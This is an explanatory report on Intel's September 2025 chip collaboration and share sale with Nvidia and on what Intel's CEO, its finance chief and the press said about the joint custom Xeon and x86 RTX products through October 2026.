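# Intel's May 2026 confirmation that it is still developing chips with Nvidia

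## Intel, Nvidia and the parts of a computer they make

On 10 May 2026 Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the American chipmaker Intel, wrote on the social network X that Intel was developing new products with Nvidia, the dominant maker of chips for artificial intelligence. The remark was part of a message congratulating Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on an honorary doctorate, according to *Intel CEO promises partnership with Nvidia will produce "exciting new products"* (Kundu, 2026).

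Intel's May 2026 message ("the May post") concerned work that Intel and Nvidia had announced in September 2025, when Nvidia also agreed to buy $5 billion of Intel's shares. Their joint release, *NVIDIA and Intel to Develop AI Infrastructure and Personal Computing Products* (2025), described two product lines. For data centers, Intel would build custom server processors for Nvidia to put in its AI systems. This report calls them "the custom Xeon", after Intel's brand of server chips. For personal computers, Intel would make and sell a processor with built-in Nvidia graphics ("the x86 RTX chip"). RTX is Nvidia's brand of PC graphics.

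### What a CPU and a GPU do

The central processing unit, or CPU, runs a computer's operating system and most of its software. It has fairly few cores, from a handful in a cheap laptop to a hundred or more in a large server, and each core works quickly through varied instructions, where one step often depends on the result of the last. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has thousands of much simpler arithmetic units that carry out the same calculation on many numbers at once. In a PC game, the CPU works out what happens next and the GPU computes the color of several million pixels, dozens of times a second.

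AI relies on the kind of arithmetic that GPUs do well. Training a large model (adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well) and inference (using the finished model) both consist mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers. Most entries in the resulting table do not depend on one another, so a GPU can compute thousands of them at once.

An AI server still needs a CPU to keep its GPUs busy. This host CPU fetches data from storage or the network, arranges it in batches, starts the GPUs' calculations and passes on the results. If it is too slow, GPUs that cost far more than it does sit idle. Intel already sold host CPUs for AI servers before its agreement with Nvidia. According to Intel's results for the second quarter of 2025, its Xeon 6776P was the host CPU of the DGX B300, then Nvidia's newest AI server. Intel promoted the chip's adjustable core speeds as a way to help the GPUs run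 faster.

How many CPUs an AI data center needs depends on what it does. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said in April 2026 that there were seven or eight GPUs for every CPU in training, but only three or four in inference (Oreskovic, 2026, *Intel CEO Lip Bu Tan crushed Wall Street targets on his 1-year anniversary*). He thought the numbers could become equal, or CPUs could even outnumber GPUs, as AI agents spread. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, calling on other programs that mostly run on CPUs. Intel sells CPUs, so his forecast deserves some caution.

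### Why software ties buyers to x86 or Arm

Every CPU runs a fixed set of basic commands, called its instruction set. CPUs from Intel and its rival AMD use one called x86. The main alternative is Arm, which the British company of the same name licenses to other chip designers. Phones, Apple's recent Macs and Nvidia's own CPUs use Arm.

Software developers usually distribute a program already translated into the commands of one instruction set, so an Arm CPU cannot directly run a program built for x86, or vice versa. Developers can translate the source code again for the other set, and they have done so for much of the open-source software on servers. But a company that runs an old accounting package, or a program whose supplier has gone out of business, may not have the source code. Even if it does, somebody must test the new version along with every library and driver it relies on. Alternatively,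 a separate program can translate x86 commands into Arm commands as the software runs. Apple used this method when it began moving the Mac from Intel's chips to its own Arm chips in 2020. This usually makes the software somewhat slower, and it tends to fail with software that works close to the hardware, such as device drivers and the anti-cheating tools in some PC games.

The tie therefore depends on cost and risk. It is strongest in Windows PCs and in corporate data centers that run programs built up over decades. It is weakest among the big cloud companies, which write much of their own software and can afford to adapt it. In *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*, Tan and Zinsner (2026) called x86 "the most widely deployed compute architecture in the world". That is reasonable for the PCs and servers now in use, but not if phones are included.

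Most AI programs that run on Nvidia's GPUs use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving them to another maker's GPUs takes work. CUDA works with both x86 and Arm host CPUs, so a customer can be committed to Nvidia for GPUs and to x86 for the rest of its system. The custom Xeon is for these customers.

### Chiplets, connections and racks

Chipmakers once put a whole processor on a single piece of silicon. Many now make several smaller pieces, called chiplets or tiles, and join them in one package. Different factories can then make different pieces, and a flaw in the silicon ruins one small piece instead of a large one. Intel's Panther Lake laptop processor, released at the end of 2025, has its CPU cores on one chiplet and its GPU on another.

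Panther Lake is also a system-on-chip (SoC), which combines a CPU, a GPU and other parts of a computer, such as the circuits that control memory, in one package. Laptop makers like SoCs because they save space and power, and Tan and Zinsner counted more than 200 laptop designs that use Panther Lake. The x86 RTX chip is also planned as an SoC, with an Nvidia GPU chiplet in the package.

When the CPU and GPU are in separate packages, they need a connection to exchange data. The industry standard is PCIe, which any manufacturer can build into its products. The graphics card in a desktop PC plugs into a PCIe slot, so an AMD or Nvidia card will work whichever company made the CPU. Nvidia has also developed NVLink, a faster connection that joins its GPUs to one another and to CPUs that have the matching circuits. The DGX B300 uses NVLink between its eight GPUs but PCIe between the GPUs and the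 Xeons, because ordinary Xeons lack the NVLink circuits planned for the custom Xeon.

NVLink matters most in a rack-scale system, a cabinet of servers whose GPUs are linked so closely that they work as one machine. Nvidia's NVL72 links 72 GPUs. A model too large for one GPU can be spread over all of them, and the speed of the links between them limits how fast the whole system runs. In mid-2025 the NVL72 used 36 of Nvidia's own Arm chips as its host CPUs. A customer who wanted x86 host CPUs could buy a server such as the DGX B300, but not an NVL72.

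### Intel in mid-2025

A foundry manufactures chips designed by other companies. The largest is TSMC in Taiwan, which makes Nvidia's GPUs. Intel originally designed CPUs and made them in its own factories. It later opened those factories to outside customers under the name Intel Foundry, but attracted few. Of the $4.5 billion that Intel Foundry took in during the last quarter of 2025, Tan and Zinsner attributed $222 million to outside customers. Nearly all the rest came from Intel's product divisions paying for their own chips. The $222 million included orders from Altera, a former subsidiary, which counted as outside business once Intel had sold a majority of it. Some of Intel's PC processors contained silicon made by TSMC.

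Intel's accounts for the quarter that ended in June 2025 show how unevenly its businesses were doing.

| Intel division, second quarter of 2025 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| PC processors | $7.9 billion | $2.1 billion profit |
| Server CPUs and AI chips | $3.9 billion | $0.6 billion profit |
| Foundry | $4.4 billion | $3.2 billion loss |

The two product divisions together earned about $2.7 billion. In a quarter with $1.9 billion of restructuring charges, costs that Intel assigned to no division offset all of those earnings, leaving the company with an operating loss almost exactly equal to the foundry's. The foundry's main customer was Intel itself, so the split between profitable CPUs and unprofitable factories depends partly on the prices Intel's divisions charged each other. Those prices don't affect the company's net loss for the quarter, which was $2.9 billion.

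Intel was short of money but not close to insolvency. It had about $51 billion of debt and $21 billion of cash and short-term investments. Its operations generated $2.1 billion of cash during the quarter, but after spending on factories and equipment, its own measure of free cash flow was about negative $1 billion. It was cutting its core workforce by roughly 15%, had abandoned planned projects in Germany and Poland, and was slowing construction of a plant in Ohio.

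Tan had inherited most of this. He became chief executive on 18 March 2025, according to Intel's announcement of his appointment (2025), after running Cadence, which makes chip-design software, from 2009 to 2021. Many observers at the time, including former Intel directors, wondered whether the company should sell its factories or split them off, Oreskovic recalled a year later. Tan said in April 2026 that people had been asking "whether we could survive".

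SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, was one of two investors that came forward in August 2025. On 18 August it agreed to buy $2 billion of new Intel shares at $23 each, according to its joint release with Intel (2025). SoftBank also owns most of Arm, whose instruction set competes with x86, and Intel is the largest maker of x86 CPUs. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US securities regulator, records the sale of 86,956,522 shares to SoftBank on 26 September, eight days after the announcement with Nvidia.

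The larger sum came from the US government. Under terms Intel published on 22 August 2025, the government agreed to buy 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake, for $8.9 billion. Price and Liedtke (2025) of the Associated Press noted that a couple of weeks earlier President Trump had been portraying Tan as too conflicted to run the company.

Intel had already won $5.7 billion of the $8.9 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act, the law that subsidizes American chip factories, and the other $3.2 billion through Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the Defense Department. Under the new terms, Intel had to give up shares, but it got the money sooner and with fewer conditions. By the end of September it had received $5.7 billion, according to its third-quarter results (2025).

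The government took no board seat and agreed, with limited exceptions, to vote as the board recommends, so its stake gives it no formal say over which chips Intel develops. For five years, it may buy a further 5% of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel's ownership of the foundry business falls below 51%. That makes splitting off the factories, which some of Intel's critics wanted, more expensive for the other shareholders.

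### Nvidia in mid-2025

Nvidia began as a maker of graphics chips for PCs, and its GPUs became the standard equipment for training and running AI models. In July 2025 it became the first listed company worth $4 trillion (Nairametrics, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as company appoints Colette Kress interim CEO*, 2026). Nvidia reported revenue of about $57 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2025, more than Intel's $52.9 billion for the whole of 2025.

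Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and has led it since, except for eleven days in November 2026. *NVIDIA-Aktie* (finanzen.net, 2026) describes how he resigned and the board then reinstated him.

Nvidia was also beginning to compete with Intel in CPUs. It had designed an Arm server CPU called Grace, the host CPU in the NVL72, and had announced a successor, Vera, for the next generation of the system. By April 2026 it was also selling a CPU without GPUs attached, which Oreskovic listed among the threats to Intel's server business. For PCs, it had spent years preparing an SoC that combines Arm CPU cores with RTX graphics, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia will announce an x86 CPU in collaboration with Intel* (2026).

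So Nvidia had its own Arm design for each of the two markets in which it was about to work with Intel, but it had no x86 CPU. Only Intel and AMD make x86 CPUs in large numbers, and AMD also sells GPUs that compete with Nvidia's in both PCs and data centers.

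## What the two companies agreed in September 2025

On 18 September 2025, Nvidia and Intel announced a deal that combined a share purchase with a collaboration to develop products. The share purchase had a fixed price and quantity, and the companies completed it that December. The collaboration has no announced end date, and the companies have published little about its terms.

### Who builds, buys and sells the chips

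In their joint release, Intel and Nvidia promised "multiple generations" of custom products for data centers and PCs, and said NVLink would connect Intel's technology to Nvidia's. They did not say how many generations there would be or how far apart, and they gave no product names, release dates, prices or performance figures.

Nvidia buys the custom Xeon from Intel and resells it inside its own AI systems, while Intel sells the x86 RTX chip with a GPU chiplet that Nvidia supplies. At a press conference the same day, Huang said Nvidia would be "a major customer of Intel server CPUs" and "quite a large supplier of GPU chiplets", according to Buntz (2025) in *NVIDIA becomes major Intel CPU buyer in $5B collaboration*.

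| | The custom Xeon | The x86 RTX chip |
|---|---|---|
| Intel provides | The CPU | The CPU and the finished processor |
| Nvidia provides | The GPUs and the rest of the AI system | The GPU chiplet |
| Who sells the product | Nvidia, inside its AI systems | Intel, as a PC processor |
| Who pays whom | Nvidia pays Intel | Intel pays Nvidia, or passes on a customer's payment |

The last entry in the table is vague because Huang's answer was vague. He said Nvidia would either sell the chiplet to Intel or supply it "in a pass-through way", which usually means that the company in the middle passes on the cost without adding a profit. The choice matters to Intel because if it buys the chiplets outright and PC makers then order fewer processors than it expected, it is left with the unsold stock.

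Nvidia will sell the custom Xeon to cloud companies, so Intel does not have to persuade them to choose it. But Intel and Nvidia have named no other buyer, and they did not say whether Intel could sell the same CPU to anyone else if Nvidia ordered fewer than planned.

The collaboration does not stop Nvidia from making CPUs or Intel from making GPUs. Buntz reported that Huang said Nvidia was "fully committed to the Arm roadmap". According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to invest $5B in Intel as part of new chip partnership* (2025), Huang also said that Nvidia would ship its Vera CPU and the generation after it, and confirmed that it was working on another CPU, the N1. In its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), Intel described plans for its own data center GPUs and named Nvidia as a competitor.

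The companies wrote in the body of the release that Intel "will build" both kinds of chip, but this was a plan, not a guarantee. In the legal notice at the end, Intel warned of "uncertainties as to the timing and success of any products" from the joint work, and of the risk that the expected benefits would not appear. The warning is not a sign that Intel had special doubts about these chips, since American companies attach such warnings to nearly every forecast to gain some legal protection if investors sue.

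### The share purchase

Nvidia and Intel signed the share purchase agreement on 15 September, three days before the announcement. According to the notice that Intel sent to the US securities regulator, Nvidia agreed to buy 214,776,632 shares at $23.28 each:

214,776,632 × $23.28 = $4,999,999,992.96

The total is $7.04 short of $5 billion, which is less than the price of one share, so the companies evidently agreed on the sum and the share price first, then calculated the number of whole shares.

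Intel created these shares for the sale, so the cash went to the company and not to existing shareholders. Intel said in its annual report that the sales to Nvidia and SoftBank would support advanced manufacturing, AI infrastructure and long-term growth. Those purposes could cover almost anything Intel does and are not limited to the joint products.

The purchase first had to pass an antitrust review under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires companies to report large acquisitions to the US antitrust agencies and wait before completing them. The agencies cleared the investment in December, according to Reuters' *Nvidia-Intel deal cleared by US antitrust agencies* (2025), which cited a notice from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Washington Examiner's *FTC clears $5 billion Nvidia-Intel deal despite antitrust concerns* reports that the FTC posted the notice on 18 December and did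 not explain the decision. Williams, in *Nvidia Intel Stake Finalised With $5 Billion Share Purchase*, dates the clearance to early December, so the agencies may have decided some days before the FTC published the notice.

Intel listed the review as a condition of the share purchase, and the FTC's clearance only allowed that purchase to go ahead. The FTC did not rule on the chips or on how the companies would sell them. The Washington Examiner went too far when it described the FTC as clearing a deal to "join forces in selling semiconductor chips".

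Intel issued the shares on 26 December 2025, with the number and price unchanged. Its financial year ended the next day, so its year-end accounts included the $5 billion. They showed $37.4 billion of cash and short-term investments, up from $22.1 billion a year earlier. Nvidia's payment made up about a third of the increase.

Nvidia's 214.8 million shares were about 4.3% of the 4,995 million Intel shares outstanding on 16 January 2026, a total that includes the newly issued shares. The US government had agreed to take roughly twice as many shares as Nvidia.

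The $23.28 a share that Nvidia agreed to pay was slightly below the market price when the deal was announced and far below it by the time Nvidia paid. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Intel shares surge 30% as Nvidia announces $5 billion investment*, quoted an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies who put the discount at 6.5% from Intel's last closing price, which implies a market price of about $24.90. A Tom's Hardware article, quoted in APH Networks' *Nvidia gives Intel a lifeline with $5 billion common stock deal*, put the discount at 36% by late December, which implies a market price of about $36. (The same article wrongly describes the September price as 6% above the market.) Nvidia's new shares were therefore worth roughly $7.8 billion when it received them.

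At $36 a share, Intel could have raised the same $5 billion by issuing about 139 million shares instead of 215 million, which would have left its other shareholders with a slightly larger part of the company. But Intel could not have sold at that price in September, and the deal helped raise the price. Intel's shares rose more than 20% on the day of the announcement, according to SiliconANGLE.

### What the shares let Nvidia do

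According to Intel's September notice, the purchase agreement gives Nvidia no "governance or information rights beyond those applicable to Intel shareholders generally". Large investors often negotiate extra rights, such as a board seat, a veto over major decisions or regular access to internal figures. As a shareholder, Nvidia can vote its shares at shareholder meetings and receives the same reports as other shareholders.

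With 4.3% of the votes, Nvidia cannot choose Intel's directors or block a merger on its own. As a shareholder, it has no right to see Intel's product plans or to order Intel to prioritize the joint chips. Its engineers will presumably see a lot of confidential design work, because they could not develop a CPU with Intel otherwise, but that access would come from the collaboration rather than from Nvidia's shares.

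Nvidia's influence over Intel is therefore mainly commercial. Nvidia can decide how many custom Xeons to order, and Intel cannot finish an x86 RTX chip without Nvidia's chiplet. How much leverage this gives Nvidia depends on contracts the companies have not published.

Owning the shares does not oblige Nvidia to buy any chips, either. Nvidia would still own the shares if the companies canceled both products. The investment gives Nvidia only a modest reason to want Intel to do well, because $5 billion was about eight days of Nvidia's revenue in late 2025.

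### The terms that are not public

The legal notice in the joint release mentions a "collaboration agreement" between Intel and Nvidia, so the companies have some agreement on the products as well as the one for the shares. The release does not make clear whether this agreement is a detailed contract or a short statement of intent.

In its September notice, Intel also accepted more legal responsibility for its account of the share sale than for its description of the chips. It reported the sale as a formal item, with the date, quantity and price. It attached the joint release, which described the chips, as "furnished" rather than "filed". Companies face an additional form of liability for misleading statements in filed documents, although the general rules against securities fraud apply to furnished ones too.

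Four months later, Intel's annual report added almost nothing about the products. Its strategy chapter has two sentences on the collaboration, which closely follow the release. Intel disclosed no order volumes, delivery deadlines, exclusivity or exit terms for the joint products in that chapter, in management's review of the year or in the note on the share sale.

Intel sometimes publishes such terms. In the same report, it disclosed that it could owe the investment firm Apollo up to $1.1 billion for delays in completing a factory in Ireland, and that it would have to buy minimum quantities of the factory's output or pay damages. Intel disclosed no similar obligations to Nvidia, which is weak evidence that it had not accepted any of that size, though it could easily have accepted smaller ones.

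The report's list of attached contracts includes Intel's share agreement with the US government and a 2011 patent agreement with Nvidia, but not the 2025 share purchase agreement or a collaboration agreement. The collaboration could still have a binding contract, because US rules generally require companies to attach important contracts outside their ordinary business, and selling processors to a large customer is ordinary business for Intel.

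It is therefore unclear whether Nvidia promised to buy a minimum number of custom Xeons, or whether Intel can put its own GPU in a similar PC chip aimed at the same buyers. The companies have also not said who pays for development, or what happens if one of them wants to stop.

### What Huang and Tan added at the press conference

Huang said at the two chief executives' press conference on the day of the announcement (Intel, *Webcast Replay*, 2025) that the companies' engineers had been "discussing and architecting solutions" for about a year. He said three architecture teams were working on the CPU itself and on the server and PC product lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Teams at Nvidia and Intel have been working in secret*.

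In chip design, architecture is the early work of deciding which parts a processor will have and how they will connect. Detailed circuit design, test chips and mass production come later. After a year of this work, the project was more than an idea the companies invented to accompany a share sale. They did not necessarily have a working chip in September 2025, and neither executive claimed they did.

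Neither company gave a release date. Based on typical development times, Anton Shilov of Tom's Hardware estimated that an Intel processor with an Nvidia chiplet would take at least three to four years from first design to volume production. Counting from 2024, he expected the first PC products in late 2027 or early 2028.

Shilov also wrote that Huang had reached preliminary agreements with Pat Gelsinger, Tan's predecessor, before the joint work began. If so, the project predates Tan's appointment as chief executive and the government's stake in Intel.

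The government had agreed to take its stake in Intel less than a month before Nvidia's announcement, and some observers suspected that it had pushed Nvidia to help, a question reporters also put to Huang. The Jefferies analyst wondered in a note to clients whether the government had "any hand in this". Loeffler recorded in *Nvidia x Intel press conference* that Desire Athow of TechRadar Pro thought the White House had encouraged Nvidia. Neither the analyst nor Athow offered evidence beyond the circumstances.

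Huang denied this, saying the Trump administration "had no involvement in this partnership at all", according to CTech's *The Trump Administration had no involvement in this partnership*. He said he had told the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about the deal that day and that Lutnick was very excited. The timing supports Huang's account of the engineering work, since a project that was about a year old in September 2025 began before Trump returned to office. It is weaker evidence about the investment, which the companies could have added much later. Huang was in a position to know, but he also had good reason to present the purchase as a purely commercial decision.

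### No order for Intel's foundry

Much of the press conference concerned whether Nvidia would have Intel manufacture its chips, which the executives did not want to discuss. Huang praised TSMC and said that the partnership was "100% focused" on the custom CPUs, CTech reported. Tan also expressed respect for TSMC and said only that "we can talk about the process down the road" when discussing manufacturing. Loeffler noted that neither man would say which foundry or process the joint chips would use, and that Tan did not rule out Intel's own. The companies announced no foundry or manufacturing commitment as part of the deal, according to *Nvidia Will Contribute $5 Billion to Intel to Build Custom x86 Chip* (2025).

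With the custom Xeon, Nvidia is buying a finished Intel product, whereas a foundry customer brings its own design. This is consistent with Intel designing and manufacturing the CPUs, as described in the release's subtitle. Intel's factories may still get work from the custom Xeon, but Intel would record that work as an internal order, as it does for its other processors. Some of the silicon could come from TSMC, which Intel expected to keep using for parts of its current and future products.

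The x86 RTX chip is somewhat closer to foundry work. Huang pointed to Foveros, Intel's technology for stacking chiplets in one package, as a way to join Nvidia's GPU to Intel's CPU. Intel would then be assembling Nvidia silicon, though inside a processor that Intel sells. Intel had no announced order to manufacture the GPU chiplet, which would be a separate job.

Nvidia's money helped Intel pay for its factories but did not bring them a new customer. Intel's foundry still had few outside customers, and Intel had said that it might pause or abandon 14A, its next manufacturing process, if it could not find a major customer for it. Dave Vellante, an analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE, would have preferred Nvidia to put its first $5 billion into the foundry by committing to buy large volumes of wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. He called such a commitment "the missing piece".

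## What Intel and Nvidia have said since the deal

Carnegie Mellon University held its graduation ceremony on 10 May 2026. Jensen Huang gave the keynote speech and received an honorary doctorate in science and technology, according to Mujtaba (2026), in *Intel's Lip-Bu Tan Teases "Exciting New Products" With NVIDIA*. Lip-Bu Tan placed the doctoral hood on Huang's shoulders. Kundu writes that Huang had chosen Tan to do this.

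Tan posted photographs on X the same day. Most of the May post was personal. He called Huang "my good friend", praised his contributions to AI and wrote that placing the hood had been an honor. One sentence was about business, and PC Gamer used it in its headline, *Lip-Bu Tan says 'Intel and Nvidia are collaborating to develop exciting new products'* (2026).

### What Tan's sentence establishes

The statement "Intel and Nvidia are collaborating to develop exciting new products!" implies that work on the chips had continued and that the deal was more than a shareholding. It would still have been true if the project had been in serious trouble. For example, the companies could have postponed both chips by two years, or Nvidia could have cut the number of custom Xeons it expected to buy. They could even have dropped the x86 RTX chip, because two generations of the custom Xeon would justify the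 plural "products".

Tan gave no product name, release date, customer or factory. He also left it unclear whether "new" meant the chips announced in September 2025 or additional ones. The simpler reading is that he meant the announced chips, since neither of those had come out.

The post is good evidence for the narrow claim that work was continuing on 10 May. Tan runs one of the two companies and was describing the present rather than making a forecast. He was also congratulating Huang, who would have known if the claim was false. US law against misleading investors covers social media as well as formal reports. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued Elon Musk over posts on X, then called Twitter, about taking Tesla private.

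Calling the products "exciting" carried much less legal risk. American courts generally treat vague praise as sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on, so Tan could have used the word for almost any chip.

In January Tan named the type of server chip that Intel was building for Nvidia, and in March David Zinsner, Intel's finance chief, gave a rough date for the joint products. The May post contained neither detail and was useful mainly because it was more recent. TweakTown's *Intel CEO confirms ongoing collaboration with NVIDIA on new products* overstated the post's significance by calling it the clearest public signal of progress since the companies announced their partnership.

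### What reporters added to the post

Reporters had only ten words to work with, so they added background from the companies' September 2025 release and from leaks, often placing the two in neighboring paragraphs.

| Detail in the coverage | Reported by | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| An Intel x86 CPU for Nvidia's AI systems | Kundu, Mujtaba, TweakTown | September 2025 release |
| A PC processor with Nvidia RTX graphics | Kundu, Mujtaba, TweakTown | September 2025 release |
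| The name "Serpent Lake" for the PC processor | Kundu, Mujtaba, TweakTown | Leaks |
| Manufacture by TSMC | Kundu | Leaks |
| Arrival of the PC processor in 2028 or 2029 | Mujtaba | Not given |
| Arrival of the PC processor by the 2026 holiday season | TweakTown | Unnamed analysts |

The last two rows show that some of the coverage had little basis in the post. Two articles about the same sentence, which gave no release date, reported dates at least a year apart, and probably two or three. The earlier date also conflicts with what Zinsner had told investors two months before, though TweakTown warned readers that the timing was speculative.

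Kundu's article introduces the custom Xeon with "according to reports", although Intel and Nvidia had announced the chip themselves. It uses much the same language for the PC processor's leaked name and manufacturing process. A reader new to the subject couldn't tell from the article that Intel had confirmed both chips but not those leaked details.

Several outlets may also be repeating the same detail from a single source. TrendForce's *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Hints at Exciting New Products With NVIDIA* (2026) credits the 2028–2029 date to Wccftech, which published Mujtaba's article. It also quotes Tan as writing "new and exciting products", which is Mujtaba's wording. Tan wrote "exciting new products". The meaning is the same, but the error suggests that TrendForce took the quotation from Wccftech without checking it against Tan's post.

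### The share price on 11 May

Intel's shares rose 2% and reached a record high on the Monday after the post, according to *Intel Stock Rose To Record High On New Products With Nvidia* (Ranasinghe, 2026). Ranasinghe's other figures make it doubtful that the post caused the rise, though the headline implies it did.

The shares had already gained more than 242% since the start of the year. Over about 89 trading days, that is an average of roughly 1.4% a day, compounded:

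1.014⁸⁹ ≈ 3.4

A 242% rise put the price at 3.42 times its starting level, so a 2% gain was only slightly better than Intel's average day in 2026. A share rising that fast often reaches record highs.

The Wall Street Journal had also reported the previous Friday that Intel and Apple had a preliminary agreement for Intel to make chips for some Apple products. A new foundry customer of Apple's size would matter far more to Intel than a reminder of a partnership investors already knew about. Tan posted on a Sunday, when the stock market was closed, so Monday's opening price reflected the whole weekend's news and did not isolate the effect of his message.

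The rise was also small compared with the jump of more than 20% in September 2025, when investors first heard of the products and Nvidia's investment. In May 2026 they learned, at most, that work on the products was continuing.

### Intel's statements from October 2025 to October 2026

American listed companies report their results every quarter, and their executives then hold a call with investment analysts. On Intel's calls, Tan and Zinsner read prepared remarks and then take questions. Intel publishes the remarks, such as *Comments from CEO Lip-Bu Tan and CFO Dave Zinsner* (2026) for the January call and later editions for April and July. Awkward subjects are more likely to come up in the questions, because executives have less control over them than over the remarks.

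| Date | Occasion | What Intel said about the joint chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Quarterly results | "Multiple generations" of data center and PC products |
| 22 January 2026 | Prepared remarks | A custom Xeon "fully integrated" with NVLink |
| 22 January 2026 | Analysts' questions | Nothing, and no analyst asked |
| January 2026 | Annual report | Two sentences close to the September release |
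| Early March 2026 | Call with investors | "A couple [of] years out"; progress "great" |
| 23 April 2026 | Prepared remarks | Nothing; Nvidia appears as a buyer of a standard Xeon |
| 23 April 2026 | Analysts' questions | Nothing; an analyst names Nvidia as a competitor |
| 10 May 2026 | The May post | Work on "exciting new products" continues |
| 23 July 2026 | Prepared remarks | Nothing |
| 29 October 2026 | Quarterly call | Apparently nothing |

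In October 2025, Intel still described both halves of the collaboration, with products for cloud companies, other businesses and consumers. By January, Tan was talking only about the server half. He said Intel continued "to work closely with Nvidia" on the custom Xeon and that the chip would bring x86 performance to "AI host nodes", the parts of an AI system that contain the host CPUs. He mentioned the chip just after Diamond Rapids and Coral Rapids, the next two generations of ordinary Xeon, but gave no date.

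Tan did not mention the x86 RTX chip in January. He named two other PC processors, Panther Lake, which had just gone on sale, and Nova Lake, which Intel expected at the end of 2026. Neither he nor Zinsner mentioned the x86 RTX chip in the prepared remarks for April or July. In July Zinsner promoted Intel's own Arc graphics, including a new family of processors for handheld gaming devices. The official evidence that work continues is therefore weaker for the PC chip than for the custom Xeon, because it consists largely of general references to "products", which may not have covered both.

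Intel has an ordinary commercial reason to keep quiet about the PC chip. If it says too much about a future processor with Nvidia graphics, laptop makers and customers may wait for it instead of buying Intel's current processors.

Zinsner gave the most specific official timing. He told investors in early March 2026 that "it's a couple [of] years out before those products come to market" and that progress so far had been "great", according to PC Gamer. Two years from then would be early 2028, within the range Anton Shilov had estimated for the first PC products.

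PC Gamer used the remark to answer a rumor. On 11 March an analyst called Jukan wrote on X that some investment-bank analysts thought Nvidia might unveil an x86 CPU made with Intel at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference, the following week. The magazine's headline says that Intel "shoots down the whole idea", but Zinsner spoke the week before Jukan's post, so he was not replying to it. His estimate made a finished chip at GTC very unlikely, though Nvidia could still have announced a name or a few specifications.

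Zinsner's distant date is more believable because an executive who wants to please investors has an incentive to name an early one. PC Gamer's writer suspected that he might be deliberately cautious, and Tan told analysts in April that his style was to "under-promise, over-deliver". But chip projects run late more often than they finish early. Zinsner's estimate is good evidence that Intel did not expect to sell the chips in 2026, but weaker evidence that they will arrive in 2028.

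The estimate also carried less legal risk than a statement about the present, because the standard warnings protect only forecasts. If the chips are delayed until 2029, investors will have little chance of winning a case over "a couple of years". They would have a better chance if Tan had said in May that work was continuing when it had already stopped.

Claims of "great" progress and "exciting" products are hard to test. Intel is more precise about chips that are closer to sale. By October 2026 it was saying that customers had early samples of Diamond Rapids to test and that the chip would enter volume production in 2027, according to AlphaSense's *Intel Corp Earnings* (2026). In the statements in the table, Intel's executives did not say that anyone had received a sample of a joint chip or that engineers had sent a finished design to a factory.

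### How much to read into the silences

Intel's executives said nothing about the joint chips on several of these calls, but the April call shows that their silence did not mean the project was fading.

At least three analysts' questions that day gave Tan a good opening to mention a Xeon with NVLink, according to the transcript in AllMind's *INTC Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Ross Seymore of Deutsche Bank asked what set Intel's server CPUs apart from x86 and Arm rivals. Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked how Intel would compete with Arm chips, and pointed out that Nvidia was planning to sell a CPU on its own. Aaron Rakers of Wells Fargo asked about the schedule for future server CPUs. Tan instead talked about Intel's factories, its ordinary Xeons and its work with SambaNova, a smaller maker of AI chips.

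He had also cited SambaNova in his prepared remarks as an example of how Intel works with makers of AI chips. Nvidia came up only when Zinsner said the company had selected the Xeon 6 as the host CPU for its DGX Rubin NVL8, an eight-GPU system. The Xeon 6 is a standard Intel product, so its selection does not show that the custom Xeon was any further along.

On 10 May, seventeen days after the April call, Tan wrote that the two companies were developing products together. They could hardly have abandoned the work before the call and restarted it by then. So development was under way when Intel's executives did not mention the joint chips on that call, even when analysts gave them the chance. Their silence on later calls is therefore weak evidence that development had stopped.

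None of the nine analysts who asked questions on the January call mentioned the custom Xeon or Nvidia, although Tan had described the chip shortly before, according to the transcript published by MarketBeat (2026). They asked about shortages, profit margins and customers for Intel's factories. Analysts mostly forecast earnings for the next year or two, and a chip that will earn nothing before 2028 makes little difference to those forecasts.

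Zinsner said in April that Intel had signed several long-term supply agreements but had not announced all of them, because some customers preferred confidentiality. He was not talking about Nvidia, but Nvidia competes with AMD and others in AI systems and would have obvious reasons to keep the details of a future CPU private.

Tan can also be vague about chips that plainly exist. In January Harlan Sur of JPMorgan asked him whether Intel had finished designing Diamond Rapids and sent it for manufacture. Tan did not answer, and talked instead about Intel's focus on the high-end version and a feature planned for Coral Rapids. Nine months later, customers were testing Diamond Rapids samples.

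Tan and Zinsner did not mention Nvidia in Intel's July remarks, though they named Google Cloud, SambaNova, Foxconn and the security company Fortinet. Those mentions mostly concerned recent announcements or business that was already bringing in revenue. Tan also said that Intel wanted to make more "purpose-built" processors based on its x86 CPUs. The custom Xeon would fit that description, but he did not say whether he was including it.

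Less information is available about the October 2026 call. In *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand*, Martin (2026) reports that Tan explained why Intel could not make enough server CPUs and warned of a slowdown in PC sales. Martin does not mention the joint chips, and neither does AlphaSense's longer summary, which covers Intel's plans for servers, PCs and its own AI chips. Because articles and summaries omit most of what people say on a call, these two could easily have left out a brief reference to Nvidia, but they probably would have included a release date or a major change to the project.

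### What Nvidia's executives have promoted

Nvidia's executives promoted the company's own CPUs in 2026. At GTC in March, Huang announced plans to push further into the CPU business, which Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Makes Trillion-Dollar Forecast at Annual Product Expo* (2026) called Intel's "home turf". In June, four weeks after the May post, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, spoke at a Bank of America conference. *NVIDIA @ BofA Global Technology Conference 2026* (Keating, 2026) summarizes the pitch for Vera, Nvidia's newest Arm CPU, as roughly twice the performance of the alternatives. Nvidia was aiming Vera at AI agents, which Tan and Zinsner expected to increase demand for Xeons.

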